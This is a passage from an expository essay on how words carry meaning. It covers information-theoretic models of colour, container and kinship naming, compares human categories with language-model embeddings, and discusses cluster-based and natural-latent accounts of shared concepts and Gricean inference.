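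The last column shows how far the listener's meaning is from the speaker's. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D[m‖m̂] = Σ m(y) log₂(m(y)/m̂(y)),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the listener gives less probability to colours that the speaker considers likely. In every row, accuracy and divergence add up to 0.95. To see why, let m₀(y) be what the listener expects before hearing any word. For any meaning, word and colour,

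log₂(m(y)/m₀(y)) = log₂(m(y)/m̂_w(y)) + log₂(m̂_w(y)/m₀(y)).

Now average each term over all the meanings, words and colours. The left side becomes I(M;Y), the information that the speaker's own perception carries about the colour. The first term on the right becomes the expected divergence. The second becomes the accuracy, because m̂_w is the average of the meanings that speakers express with w. So

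I(W;Y) = I(M;Y) − E[D[m‖m̂_w]].

The choice of words does not affect I(M;Y), which is 0.95 bits in the example. Any change in the words that raises the accuracy therefore lowers the expected divergence by the same amount, so maximising accuracy is equivalent to minimising expected divergence.

β is the number of bits of complexity worth accepting for one bit of accuracy. If β is 1 or less, a single word is best, since accuracy never exceeds complexity. Of the four vocabularies in the table, the single word scores best until β reaches about 1.56. The pair of words for neighbouring shades is then best until about 3.18, and having all four words is best after that. Each value of β has a best possible vocabulary, and plotting the accuracy of these vocabularies against their complexity gives a curve that no language can rise above.

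The vocabularies on this curve have a characteristic form. For a given listener, setting the derivative of the score to zero, subject to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

q(w|m) ∝ q(w) × 2^(−β D[m‖m̂_w]).

The speaker favours words that are common and whose meaning for the listener is close to her own. The best listener for this speaker is again Bayesian, and the IB method updates the two in turn until neither changes, much as the players did in the colour game. The sender in that game always chose the nearest prototype, which produced sharp boundaries. In the IB method, a higher β makes the boundaries sharper. If two words are equally common and one is closer in meaning by 1 bit, the speaker chooses it about 70% of the time when β is 1.2 and 99.9% of the time when β is 10.

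### Colour naming in 111 languages

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the theory on the 110 languages of the World Color Survey and on American English, using names that other researchers had collected for the same chips in English. They took each language's encoder directly from the proportion of speakers who used each word for each chip. They then found the value of β at which the language came closest to the best possible score, and called the remaining gap the deviation from optimality. They also measured how much the language's categories differed from those of the optimal vocabulary at the same β.

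For comparison, they applied an earlier theory by Regier, Kemp and Paul Kay. It measures accuracy in the same way but complexity by the number of common colour terms (here its logarithm). Because the earlier theory compares each language with the best vocabulary of the same complexity, the researchers also ran a version of their own model with that constraint. They divided the languages into five groups, estimated how often speakers need each colour from four of the groups, and tested the model on the fifth, repeating this so that every group had its turn. The averages were as follows:

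| Theory | Deviation from optimality | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| IB | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IB, matched for complexity | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Number of colour terms | 0.70 | 0.47 |

All the languages are close to the theoretical limit when complexity is measured in bits, but much further from it when complexity is the number of words. Part of the difference comes from how the two theories treat disagreement among speakers. Suppose speakers in the grey example choose the wrong one of their two words a quarter of the time. The complexity falls from 1 bit to 0.19 and the accuracy from 0.64 to 0.13, but there are still two words. If complexity is the number of words, this language has low accuracy for its complexity, whereas in the IB model it is just a very simple language. A learner would still have to learn both words, so the IB measure isn't obviously better.

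The low dissimilarity is harder to explain in this way, since it means that the model also predicts roughly which chips go together. It even predicts some of the disagreement. *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) reports that the optimal vocabularies have soft boundaries and often leave large regions of colour space without a consistent name, as real languages do. Imel and Zaslavsky's rotation test supports the same conclusion. Given only the efficiency of a real vocabulary and a rotated copy, a statistical classifier could identify the real one almost perfectly. Adding information about convexity hardly helped.

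The optimal vocabularies have very few categories when β is just above 1. As β rises, existing categories split at particular values, so the number of categories increases in steps. Zaslavsky and colleagues see a resemblance to the partly fixed order in which, according to Berlin and Kay, languages acquire colour terms. The four languages that Zaslavsky and colleagues illustrate have quite different categories, but the optimal vocabularies that match them occur at only slightly different values of β.

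These vocabularies carry little information. The languages in the survey have between 3 and 17 colour categories, so a colour word can carry at most 1.6 bits in the smallest vocabulary and 4.1 bits in the largest. The real figures are lower, because some words are more common than others and speakers disagree. Even the largest vocabulary therefore conveys less than half of the 8.4 bits needed to identify one of the 330 chips. But this comparison overstates what a listener misses. In the grey example, four words carry 2 bits about the speaker's meaning but only 0.95 bits about the shade, because much of the extra detail concerns differences that the speaker can't see reliably.

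Like the survey, the study involved no actual listeners. The researchers calculated accuracy from how people name chips, assuming that listeners interpret the names ideally, so their result is also only indirect evidence about how well people communicate.

### What speakers need to talk about

The calculation also requires a need distribution, p(m), which gives how often speakers want to express each meaning. Nobody has recorded how often the speakers of 110 languages talk about each of 330 colours, so Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data. For each language, they found the pattern of need that would let its vocabulary convey the most information. They then averaged these patterns to get one distribution for all languages.

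Estimating what people need to talk about from their colour vocabularies looks circular. If researchers assume that people need to talk about the colours their words distinguish well, they will find that the words suit people's needs. Testing the model on languages left out of the estimate only partly solves this, because colour vocabularies around the world resemble each other. The comparison with rotated vocabularies has a similar weakness, since it uses needs estimated from the unrotated ones.

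A better answer would be to measure need independently, as Edward Gibson and colleagues attempted to do in *Color naming across languages reflects color use* (2017). They found that speakers across languages communicate warm colours, such as reds and yellows, more precisely than blues and greens. In a collection of natural images, foreground objects also tended to have warmer colours than backgrounds. People presumably talk about objects more than backgrounds, so Gibson and colleagues concluded that colour words are adapted to what people need to talk about. They offered this as an alternative to the view that some colours are simply more striking.

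Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues showed in a reply, *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, that perception might explain both findings. They made artificial vocabularies with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres to keep the squared distances small. The algorithm used only the positions of 80 chips in CIELAB and no information about need, yet the resulting vocabularies also favoured warm colours. The colours common in foreground objects also tended to be further from grey, so they may be common there because they attract attention.

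They went on to derive a more exact test. For the pattern of need that a vocabulary serves best,

−log p(c) = S(c) + constant,

where S(c) is the listener's average remaining uncertainty about colour c after hearing its name. A good vocabulary leaves more uncertainty about colours that people seldom mention. When they took need from Gibson's images, the two sides of the equation had a correlation of 0.83 across the chips. When they took it from the artificial vocabularies, the correlation was only 0.32. They concluded that both perception and need shape colour words.

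The correlation of 0.83 is encouraging because the images provide information about need that doesn't come from naming. But it probably exaggerates the fit, because S(c) is itself calculated using p(c). The two sides would therefore be somewhat correlated even if the vocabulary had nothing to do with need, and this correlation would be stronger the more need varies between colours. Need varies more in the image data than in the data from the artificial vocabularies.

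Needs also differ between cultures, which a single distribution for all languages ignores. Imel and Zaslavsky cite a finding that languages of cold regions are less likely to use the same word for ice and snow. Colour researchers could estimate a separate need distribution for each language by using the model to infer which needs would make its vocabulary efficient. The results might be informative about the culture, but they couldn't be evidence that the vocabulary is efficient, because the method assumes it is. Testing that would require measuring what people in each culture talk about.

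The pattern of need affects whether efficient categories are convex. In *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) compared real and optimal colour vocabularies with partly scrambled ones. They found a correlation of only 0.30 between how convex a vocabulary's categories were and how close it came to the theoretical limit of efficiency. They then varied the need in artificial domains. With eleven meanings on a line and equal need for each, the correlation was 0.93. When 91% of the need was for the two ends of the line, it fell to 0.29. In another domain, where the two ends had the same meaning and most of the need, the correlation was −0.95, because an efficient vocabulary there uses one word for both ends even though other things lie between them. So convexity may be a by-product of efficiency for colours, as Imel and Zaslavsky concluded, but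 it wouldn't be for every pattern of need.

### Containers and animals

If the theory applied only to colour, it would support the naming claim but not the word-meaning claim. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues tested it on household containers in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019). They used the names that 32 Dutch speakers, 30 French speakers and 30 people who spoke both languages gave to 192 pictures of containers. Containers have no standard perceptual space like CIELAB for colour, so they measured similarity using an experiment in which 65 other Dutch speakers sorted the pictures into piles. They treated two containers as more similar the more often people put them in the same pile, and represented the meaning of each container as a probability distribution over the containers similar to it.

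For each language, the researchers also created 10,000 imaginary vocabularies by shuffling which containers the words applied to. The deviation from optimality was 0.16 for Dutch and 0.18 for French, compared with averages of 0.29 and 0.31 for the shuffled vocabularies. The dissimilarity was 0.11 for both languages, compared with 0.59 and 0.56. Each real vocabulary did better than all of its shuffled versions. The results were similar, though the fit was worse, when the researchers assumed that people need to talk about every container equally often. This last result is the best reply so far to the charge of circularity, because an equal need distribution can't favour the real vocabularies.

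The best value of β was about 1.2. On the optimal curve, one more bit of complexity increases accuracy by 1/β bits, so these languages stop adding distinctions when an extra bit of complexity would increase accuracy by less than about 0.83 bits. Zaslavsky and colleagues report a similarly weak preference for accuracy in colour naming. With β this close to 1, optimal speakers often choose different words for the same thing, as real speakers do.

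The container study may also be circular, because the people who sorted the pictures knew the Dutch words and may have put things in the same pile partly because they have the same name. The researchers acknowledge that their similarity space needs further validation. Dutch and French are also closely related, and the model makes mistakes. For example, it wrongly predicts that Dutch, like French, will distinguish between two sorts of bottle, *bouteille* and *flacon*.

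The evidence on animals covers more languages but is less precise. In 1984 Cecil Brown proposed, from data on 144 languages, that languages tend to acquire general words for fish, birds and snakes first, then words for mammals and for small creatures such as worms and insects. Zaslavsky and colleagues represented animals by the features people listed for them, and found that the optimal categories split in a way that matched parts of Brown's order. Other researchers have criticised Brown's data as too inaccurate. The features include what animals do as well as how they look, so if the result holds, the space that words compress is not purely perceptual.

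### Words for relatives

Kinship was an early success for efficiency theories. In 2012 Kemp and Regier reported that the kinship vocabularies of many languages have a near-optimal balance between simplicity and informativeness. They measured complexity by the number of logical rules needed to define a language's terms. "Mother" is simple to define because it means a female parent, whereas a word that covered only grandmothers and younger brothers would need more rules.

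Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, reassessed kinship with a version of the IB model. They measured need separately for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese by counting phrases such as "my mother" in large collections of text. They also allowed for listeners who aren't ideal, and treated the speaker's meaning as exact instead of blurred, which is reasonable because people don't confuse their brother with their aunt.

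Removing the blur has a large effect. Let C be the complexity of a vocabulary, H(U) the uncertainty about which relative the speaker will mention, and L the information the listener loses. Le and colleagues prove that

L = H(U) − C + E[D[q̃‖q_l]],

where q̃ is how an ideal listener would interpret a word and q_l is how the actual listener interprets it. The last term is the cost of a mismatch between speaker and listener, which the colour model left out. For an ideal listener it is zero, so L = H(U) − C, and that is also the equation of the optimal curve. Every vocabulary with an ideal listener is therefore exactly optimal, including one with a word for grandmothers and younger brothers. It is the same result as in the grey example, where a speaker with perfect vision had no reason to group neighbouring shades.

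Le and colleagues report that all four languages lie exactly on the curve when listeners are ideal, but this follows from their definitions and is not a discovery about kinship. They acknowledge that vocabularies on the curve can be too ambiguous to be of much use. When simulated listeners made errors 0.1% to 2% of the time, the languages moved away from the curve, and more errors moved them further, which also follows from the equation.

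Efficiency alone doesn't explain why people group the things they do, because something has to make some groupings better than others of the same complexity. In the colour model, this is the perceptual space. In Kemp and Regier's theory of kinship, it is how easily people can define a category with rules, which need not involve distance. Evidence that languages are efficient is therefore not always evidence that they divide up a continuous space. The same caution applies to research on the efficiency of pronouns, verbs of movement and modal words such as "must".

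### Why languages settle where they do

The optimal curve includes both very simple and very complex vocabularies. A language with a single colour word would lie on it, at zero complexity and zero accuracy. The theory therefore limits which vocabularies are likely without explaining why one language has three colour terms and another has eleven. The researchers choose β for each language after seeing its vocabulary. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) cites a related objection from the linguist Stephen Levinson, that the theory doesn't describe how efficient vocabularies arise.

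Imitation is one process that could produce efficient vocabularies. *Agent-based imitation dynamics can yield efficiently compressed population-level vocabularies* (Imel, Futrell and colleagues, 2026) simulated large populations of senders and receivers playing a signalling game about quantities. As in the colour game, closer guesses earned more, but players sometimes mistook one quantity for a similar one. They tended to copy strategies that had worked well for others, though imprecisely. The vocabularies that emerged were nearly optimal, even though no player tried to reduce complexity.

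The simulations also suggest what might determine β. Where a vocabulary ended up on the curve depended partly on how close a guess had to be to earn a good payoff, and the players' tendency to confuse similar quantities limited how accurate the vocabulary could become. If the same is true of colours, people who need to be exact about them should have more complex colour vocabularies. Researchers could then predict β instead of fitting it afterwards, but so far the evidence comes from an artificial domain.

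Efficient vocabularies might also come from learning. Gyevnar and colleagues rebuilt the colour model and combined it with a simulation of how children learn colour words. They found that learning alone can be enough to produce efficient vocabularies, provided learners generalise from one colour to another much as speakers do. They suggest that learning could also help explain the balance between complexity and accuracy. However, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, obtained efficient, human-like colour vocabularies from neural networks that both learned from earlier generations and communicated with each other. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, got a similar result from networks that only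 played a colour game.

Since such different processes lead to efficient vocabularies, we can infer little from a vocabulary's efficiency about which of them produced it. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret efficiency as a sign that the need to communicate shaped colour words. The naming data are also compatible with people having mostly learned words by generalising from similar examples, which made the words good for communication as a result.

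### Comparing human categories with those of language models

A direct challenge to the idea that human categories are efficient comes from Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They also took embeddings of the same items from more than 40 language models. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word as a point in a space with many dimensions. Using k-means, they sorted these points into clusters, and then scored the clusters and the human categories with the formula

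I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category),

with β set to 1. X is the item and C is its category, and lower scores are again better. The clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters they tried. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress more efficiently, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more of the richness of meaning and allow more flexible thinking.

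The formula resembles the IB score. Both add complexity, in bits, to a measure of what the listener or the category loses. The second terms are related because the divergence between two Gaussian clouds of the same width is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. But in the colour model, the width of the clouds comes from data on human vision and determines how many bits a given distance corresponds to. Shani and colleagues have no such conversion and add bits directly to squared distances in an embedding space, where the units are arbitrary. Making all the coordinates in an embedding ten times larger would make the second term a hundred times larger.

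The comparison also favours the clusters. The k-means algorithm is designed to minimise squared distances, which the second term measures, in the same embedding space that the researchers use for scoring. Human categories didn't develop in that space, so it would be surprising if they scored better there than the clusters, however efficient they are for people.

Another finding by Shani and colleagues suggests that the embedding spaces differ from the space people use. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so an embedding that captured typicality should place "robin" closer to "bird". The correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for the language model BERT, and below 0.15 for most of the models designed to generate text. The clusters agreed with human categories well above chance, so the models capture many of the same groupings, but much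 less of the structure inside them.

The worse score of human categories therefore does not contradict the results on colour. Those results concern whether a vocabulary preserves the distinctions that people perceive and need to communicate, and Shani and colleagues' measure takes account of neither perception nor need. A comparable test would place the same 1,049 items in a space built from people's similarity judgments, estimate how often people need to talk about each item, and compare the human categories with the best possible categories in that space.

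## Words as pointers to clusters in the world

The geometric and information-theoretic versions of the categorisation account both start from how similar things seem to people and what people need to talk about. A third version starts from the things themselves. Dogs resemble each other in many ways, and there is little in between dogs and cats, so two people who have never met could each form the category "dog" by looking around. They would then only need to agree on the label.

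### Thingspace

Eliezer Yudkowsky described words as pointers to clusters in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008). Thingspace is an imaginary space with a dimension for every property a thing can have. A robin is a point in it, with coordinates for its mass, volume, shape and DNA. Robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight clusters near the centre of the region that birds occupy, with eagles close by and penguins and ostriches much further out. Yudkowsky thinks that people formed the category "bird" by observing this arrangement. The definition "feathered flying things" wrongly excludes penguins, but it only has to lead the listener to the right cluster.

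Thingspace is much larger than a perceptual space, since nobody can see a robin's DNA. Perception still plays a part, because Yudkowsky measures the distance between birds by how similar they seem to people. But exact distances and boundaries matter less when the clusters have gaps between them. Two speakers who draw the line between birds and mammals in slightly different places will still sort almost every animal the same way, because hardly any fall between the two lines. By contrast, on an evenly filled scale of greys, any difference between two speakers' boundaries will cause some misunderstandings.

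Not every group of things deserves a word. In *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that a word for a combination of properties shortens messages only if the properties occur together more often than chance would predict. An efficient code uses −log₂(p) bits for something with probability p. Suppose that one person in eight has green eyes, which takes 3 bits to say, and one in four has black hair, which takes 2. If the two are independent, one person in 32 has both. A special word for these people would take 5 bits, exactly as many as naming the two properties separately. If one person in 16 has both, the special word takes only 4 bits. The saving is

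log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

and its average over all combinations of eye and hair colour is the mutual information between the two.

Yudkowsky invents the word "wiggin" for a green-eyed, black-haired person. The word would be useful if green eyes and black hair occurred together more often than chance would predict. It would also be useful if wiggins had something else in common, such as a taste for ketchup, which a listener could then infer. If neither is true, using the word misleads listeners into thinking that these people are worth distinguishing as a group. He allows a possible exception for very basic words such as "red", which people might use just to report what they see. This exception is a problem for the categorisation account, because most of its evidence comes from colour words.

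### Whether people can redraw the boundaries

If categories follow clusters in the world, people can be wrong about where a category begins and ends. Many would reject this and say that categories are like national borders, which are neither true nor false and can only be judged by their consequences. Ancient sailors had good reasons to want a word that covered salmon, sharks and dolphins, and modern biologists have good reasons to want a different one. On this view, someone might also prefer a slightly awkward category for moral reasons.

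Zack Davis argues against this view in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) and *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021). He holds that a category boundary is only a picture of a predictive model, so nobody can move the boundary without changing the predictions. In his main example, a factory sorts blue, egg-shaped objects called bleggs, which contain the metal vanadium, from red cubes called rubes, which don't. There are eight levels of blueness, eight levels of "eggness", and vanadium is either present or absent. A table of every combination needs 128 probabilities. A model with three categories (blegg, rube and other) needs only 57, because it treats the features as independent within each category:

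P(blueness, eggness, vanadium) = Σ P(k) P(blueness|k) P(eggness|k) P(vanadium|k), summed over the categories k.

A worker who sees a very egg-shaped object in a black-and-white photograph can infer that it has a 0.96 probability of being a blegg, and so is probably blue and probably contains vanadium.

Davis compares these natural categories with a gerrymandered set that has irregular boundaries. He measures error as the average squared distance between the listener's best guess and the real object. The error is 13.63 with no message, 4.12 with the gerrymandered categories, and 1.38 with the natural ones.

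Redefining a word changes what listeners should infer from it. Suppose one kind of thing clusters around (1, 2, 3) and another, equally common, around (2, 4, 6), and someone extends the word for the first kind to cover both. A listener who hears the word should now expect the average, (1.5, 3, 4.5), which fits neither kind. If the speaker sees a first coordinate of 2 and still predicts 4 and 6 for the others, they are keeping the two clusters apart mentally, even though they use one word for both.

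Davis agrees that purposes matter, because they determine which dimensions people care about. Dolphins cluster with fish in shape and habitat, and with other mammals in many other respects. People group cyanide and hemlock as poisons because they care about human health, and a chemist who knew nothing about humans would have no reason to do so. This concedes a good deal to the opposing view, since people with different interests can find different clusters among the same things, and the world alone doesn't determine which clusters to use.

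Davis rules out changing a label for the sake of the label. Suppose that a third of jobs have high pay and an impressive title, and the other two-thirds have low pay and a humble title. A job's title then carries 0.918 bits of information about its pay. If employers give impressive titles to half of the badly paid jobs, the figure falls to 0.252 bits. Davis considers changes like this deceptive, because they usually work by exploiting what listeners still expect from the old meaning. This is convincing for job titles. But listeners who know about the new boundary aren't misled. They just learn less from the word, and they might reasonably accept that for the sake of something else. The two sides can therefore agree that redrawing a boundary loses information and disagree about whether the loss is ever justified.

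### What children's few examples imply

Davis suggests that people can be confident they share a concept of dolphins because dolphins exist. John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to express this kind of claim mathematically. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), they begin by observing that children can learn a word from a few examples, and sometimes from only one.

To see why this is surprising, suppose a child perceives only three yes-or-no features. There are 2³ = 8 kinds of thing, and a word might apply to any selection of them, so it has 2⁸ = 256 possible meanings. Identifying the right one takes 8 bits. From each example, the child learns whether the word applies to one kind of thing, which provides at most 1 bit, so the child would need examples of all eight kinds. Wentworth and Lorell consider a child whose visual input consists of a million bits. By the same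 reasoning, this child would need 2^1,000,000 examples, far more than there are atoms in the known universe.

Children must therefore have ruled out nearly all possible meanings before they hear the word. If a child has already sorted the world into 1,000 clusters, choosing one takes only about 10 bits. An adult can supply these by pointing at a single thing, if it belongs to only one cluster. But a poodle is also a dog and an animal, so the child may need a few more examples.

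This is a strong argument that children choose from a short list of possible meanings. Adults must have a similar list, or children would keep learning the wrong meanings. But the argument doesn't show where the list comes from. It could come from clusters in the world, but children could also be born with a sense of which things are alike, or they could consider only convex regions, as Gärdenfors's theory suggests.

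### Three conditions for matching concepts

It is also unclear what it means for two people's categories to match. In a probabilistic model, a category is a latent variable, a variable that helps explain the observations but that nobody observes directly. Two people could predict the same observations using quite different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell give three conditions under which the variables must nevertheless correspond. Let Alice and Bob be the two people, X₁, …, Xₙ the features they observe, X all of these features together, and Λ the label one of them gives to a thing's cluster.

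| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive agreement | Alice and Bob expect the same observations with the same probabilities | P_A(X) = P_B(X) |
| Mediation | Within a cluster, no feature gives any information about the others | P(X₁, …, Xₙ \| Λ) = P(X₁ \| Λ) × … × P(Xₙ \| Λ) |
| Redundancy | Someone who ignores any one feature can still work out the label | H(Λ \| all features except Xᵢ) ≈ 0, for every i |

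A natural latent is a variable that satisfies the second and third conditions, such as the temperature of a gas. Measuring any sizeable part of the gas is enough to find the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one part gives almost no further information about a distant part.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a stricter redundancy condition, in which each feature alone determines the label, and this makes the central proof short. Suppose Alice can work out her label from either of two features, so that Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and Bob's label satisfies mediation. For any given value of Bob's label, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies. Each value of Bob's label therefore goes with just one value of Alice's. If Bob's label is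 also redundant, the same argument works in reverse, and the two sets of labels correspond one to one. The proof needs predictive agreement because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must be equal in Bob's model as well as in Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice can't have this guarantee without a natural latent. Bob could use the first feature, X₁, as his latent variable, because it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's label would then be a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determined it. The same holds for X₂.

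Natural latents don't always exist. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier explanation of the theory, gives the example of two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The flips are independent given the bias, but a single flip isn't enough to estimate it. The theory therefore applies only where the world contains enough repetition.

### A test on irises

Wentworth and Lorell tried out the conditions on a well-known dataset of about 150 iris flowers, which gives the length and width of each flower's sepals and petals. They ran a standard clustering algorithm twice from different starting points, and treated the two runs as Alice and Bob. The results, in bits, were as follows:

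| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the label before seeing the flower | 1.570 | 1.571 |
| Information lost by ignoring sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Information lost by ignoring sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Information lost by ignoring petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Information lost by ignoring petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |
| Uncertainty about the label with all four measurements | 0.099 | 0.099 |
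| Upper bound on the mismatch | 0.366 | 0.444 |
| Measured mismatch | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The mismatch for Alice is H(Λ_A|Λ_B), the uncertainty about her label that remains for someone who knows Bob's. When mediation holds exactly, the theory gives the bound

H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ (sum of Alice's four losses) + H(Λ_A|X) + H(Λ_B|X).

For Alice this is 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits. Bob's losses add up to 0.246, so his bound is 0.444.

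The initial uncertainty about Alice's label, 1.57 bits, is close to that of three equally common clusters (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585). Learning Bob's label reduces it to 0.222 bits, so his label provides about 86% of the information in hers. A yes-or-no question has the same remaining uncertainty when one answer is about 96% likely. Part of the mismatch probably comes from borderline flowers, which neither run could classify with confidence even from all four measurements.

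As with the reversed grey words, these figures don't depend on what the clusters are called, so Alice's first cluster could be Bob's third. Alice and Bob would still have to attach words to their clusters, but one labelled flower from each would usually be enough.

This was an easy test. Both runs used the same algorithm on the same flowers, so they might have agreed because of the algorithm's assumptions rather than how irises cluster. Mediation held exactly only because the algorithm treats the measurements as independent within each cluster. In real irises they may not be, since a large flower is likely to be large in every respect. A harder test would run different algorithms on different samples of flowers and check whether the labels still matched.

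### Same features, same predictions

Alice and Bob also received the same four measurements, and the theory depends on this. If petal length and petal width are independent within a cluster, a petal's area and its ratio of length to width generally aren't. An observer who measured area and ratio instead might therefore find no natural latent where Alice finds one. The model explains how people who share features come to share categories. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it assumes matching features, and that a full theory would have to explain how people come to share them.

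Wentworth and Lorell hope to start from something more basic, a shared sense of which things are near each other in space and time. They sketch how this might work for a teacup. Its shape stays the same as it moves around, so an observer can find the shape from any one moment. Its parts move together, so an observer who knows the shape can find the cup's path from any one part. Nouns such as "teacup" might then stand for clusters of shapes, and verbs such as "free fall" for clusters of paths. But clustering shapes requires knowing which features to compare, and they admit they have no answer to this.

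The other two conditions can hold approximately, and the bound on the mismatch grows in proportion to the errors. But *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) reports that when predictive agreement is only approximate, Alice's and Bob's natural latents can be very different even if their predictions are nearly the same. For example, suppose that Alice and Bob both expect to see two long, unrelated strings of random bits, but Alice also allows a one-in-a-million chance that both strings will begin with a special marker and then repeat the same ten million random bits. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most one in a million. But Alice's natural latent has to include the shared string, if there is one, so it contains about 10 bits of information on average (one-millionth of ten million). Bob's natural latent contains no information, so it can't be used to work out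 hers.

The mismatch would hardly ever matter here, because Alice and Bob agree about everything except an event that almost never happens. But no two people make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to any real pair of speakers. It doesn't strictly apply to the two runs on the irises either, since their predictions differed slightly. The authors confirmed in the online discussion of the 2025 paper that the problem remains.

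*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) presents a version of the theory that avoids this problem. In its example, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a picture to check, and then brings what the customer expected. Both of them look for the shortest description of all the drinks around them, and separate what drinks of one kind have in common from the random details of each glass. If such a separation exists, a short computer program can translate the customer's description of each kind into the bartender's. However, no general method can compute shortest descriptions, so real people could at best approximate this. The model also assumes that both have observed all the same drinks.

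### Words that depend on the observer

The researcher Steven Byrnes raised a more general objection. He doubted that anyone could describe the list of possible meanings except as whatever the human brain's learning algorithm produces. He pointed out that many words depend on an observer. "Behind" implies someone looking from a particular position, "contaminate" implies someone with preferences, and "salient" implies someone whose attention can be drawn to one thing and away from another. Expressions such as "butterfingers" and "climbing the corporate ladder" rely on analogies.

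Wentworth accepted some of these examples more readily than others. He thought "behind" might require a certain kind of data, such as vision, but not a particular way of learning from it. He guessed that a theory of "salient" would have to include attention but could leave out most of how people learn. He largely agreed about words that express values, and he conceded that analogies make up a large part of language and would be hard to explain without a general theory of analogy.

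People could still share the concept of contamination because they have similar bodies and dislike similar things, but then the explanation depends partly on people and not only on the world. Wentworth's reply does not address a problem with the word "behind". If two people face each other across a tree, a ball that is behind it for one is in front of it for the other. They may have the same concept of "behind", but the listener still has to work out whose point of view the speaker is taking.

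In *Interoperable High Level Structures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell turned to adjectives and noticed that their two models were incompatible. In the iris model, a natural latent connects the features of a single thing, whereas in the bar model it connects different things of the same kind. They suggested that the bar model suits nouns, since someone who studied one or two mai tais closely enough could find out nearly everything that mai tais have in common. They suggested that the iris model suits adjectives, since any small patch of a car's bodywork shows what colour the car is. But this connects only the patches of one car, and the theory also has to explain why "red" can describe both a car and an apple. They proposed two explanations without settling on either.

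They expect different kinds of minds to agree less about adjectives than about nouns, because properties such as colour, texture and sweetness depend so much on human senses. Even to people with identical colour vision, each patch of the car reveals its exact shade, which is a point in colour space and not a category. If cars came in every shade from red to orange, natural latents would explain how two people could both know a car's shade, but not where they should stop saying "red" and start saying "orange". To explain that boundary, the theory would need something like Gärdenfors's prototypes or the compression of similar shades into a few words.

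## Communication as inference from partial clues

Two people can disagree about where red ends and orange begins and still agree on which car is "the red car" if only one car in the street is anywhere near red. The listener combines the word with what is in view to work out which car the speaker means. On the inferential view, most communication works this way. The listener treats a word as evidence of what the speaker intends, and infers far more than the word encodes.

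The opposing idea is that language is a code. *Characterizing the Typical Information Curves of Diverse Languages* compares language to a cryptographic code, in which the speaker turns a meaning into a message and the listener turns the message back into roughly the same meaning. The categorisation account has the same form, with categories as the entries in the codebook.

### What speakers mean

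The inferential view goes back to the British philosopher Paul Grice. In a 1957 article, he proposed that a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to have some effect on a listener, such as producing a belief, and intend this to happen partly because the listener recognises that intention. Suppose someone shows Mr X a photograph of his wife in the arms of another man. The photograph would alarm Mr X even if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene proves nothing by itself, so Mr X learns something from it only if he realises that whoever drew it is trying to inform him. In Grice's sense, only the person who made the drawing means something by it.

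Words have no special role in this definition. The friend who points at a toaster to show where the keys are means something by it, even though no convention connects toasters with keys. Conventional words just make intentions easier to recognise.

Grice later explained how listeners get from what someone says to what they intend, assuming that people in a conversation cooperate. *Changing ideas about reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) summarises his maxims as saying as much as the listener needs and no more, avoiding claims one can't support, keeping to the point and putting things in a clear order. Speakers try to follow these. "Some of the students passed" is true even if all of them passed. But a cooperative speaker who knew that all had passed would have said so, so the listener infers that some failed. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. A speaker can usually cancel it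 by adding "indeed, all of them did", as Goodman and Frank point out in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*. Cancelling what a word encodes is harder, since someone who says that a cup is red, and indeed entirely green, has contradicted themselves.

### Decoding and inference

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed Grice's idea into relevance theory in their 1986 book *Relevance*. They distinguish decoding, in which a shared rule pairs a signal with a message, from inference, in which a listener draws a conclusion that the evidence supports but doesn't guarantee. Understanding speech takes both. Decoding "She left it there" tells the listener very little, and they must infer who left what, and where.

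Sperber and Wilson replaced Grice's maxims with the single principle that every utterance leads listeners to expect it to be relevant enough to deserve their attention. An interpretation is more relevant when it allows more useful conclusions and takes less effort. Listeners try the interpretations that come to mind most easily and stop at the first one that is relevant enough.

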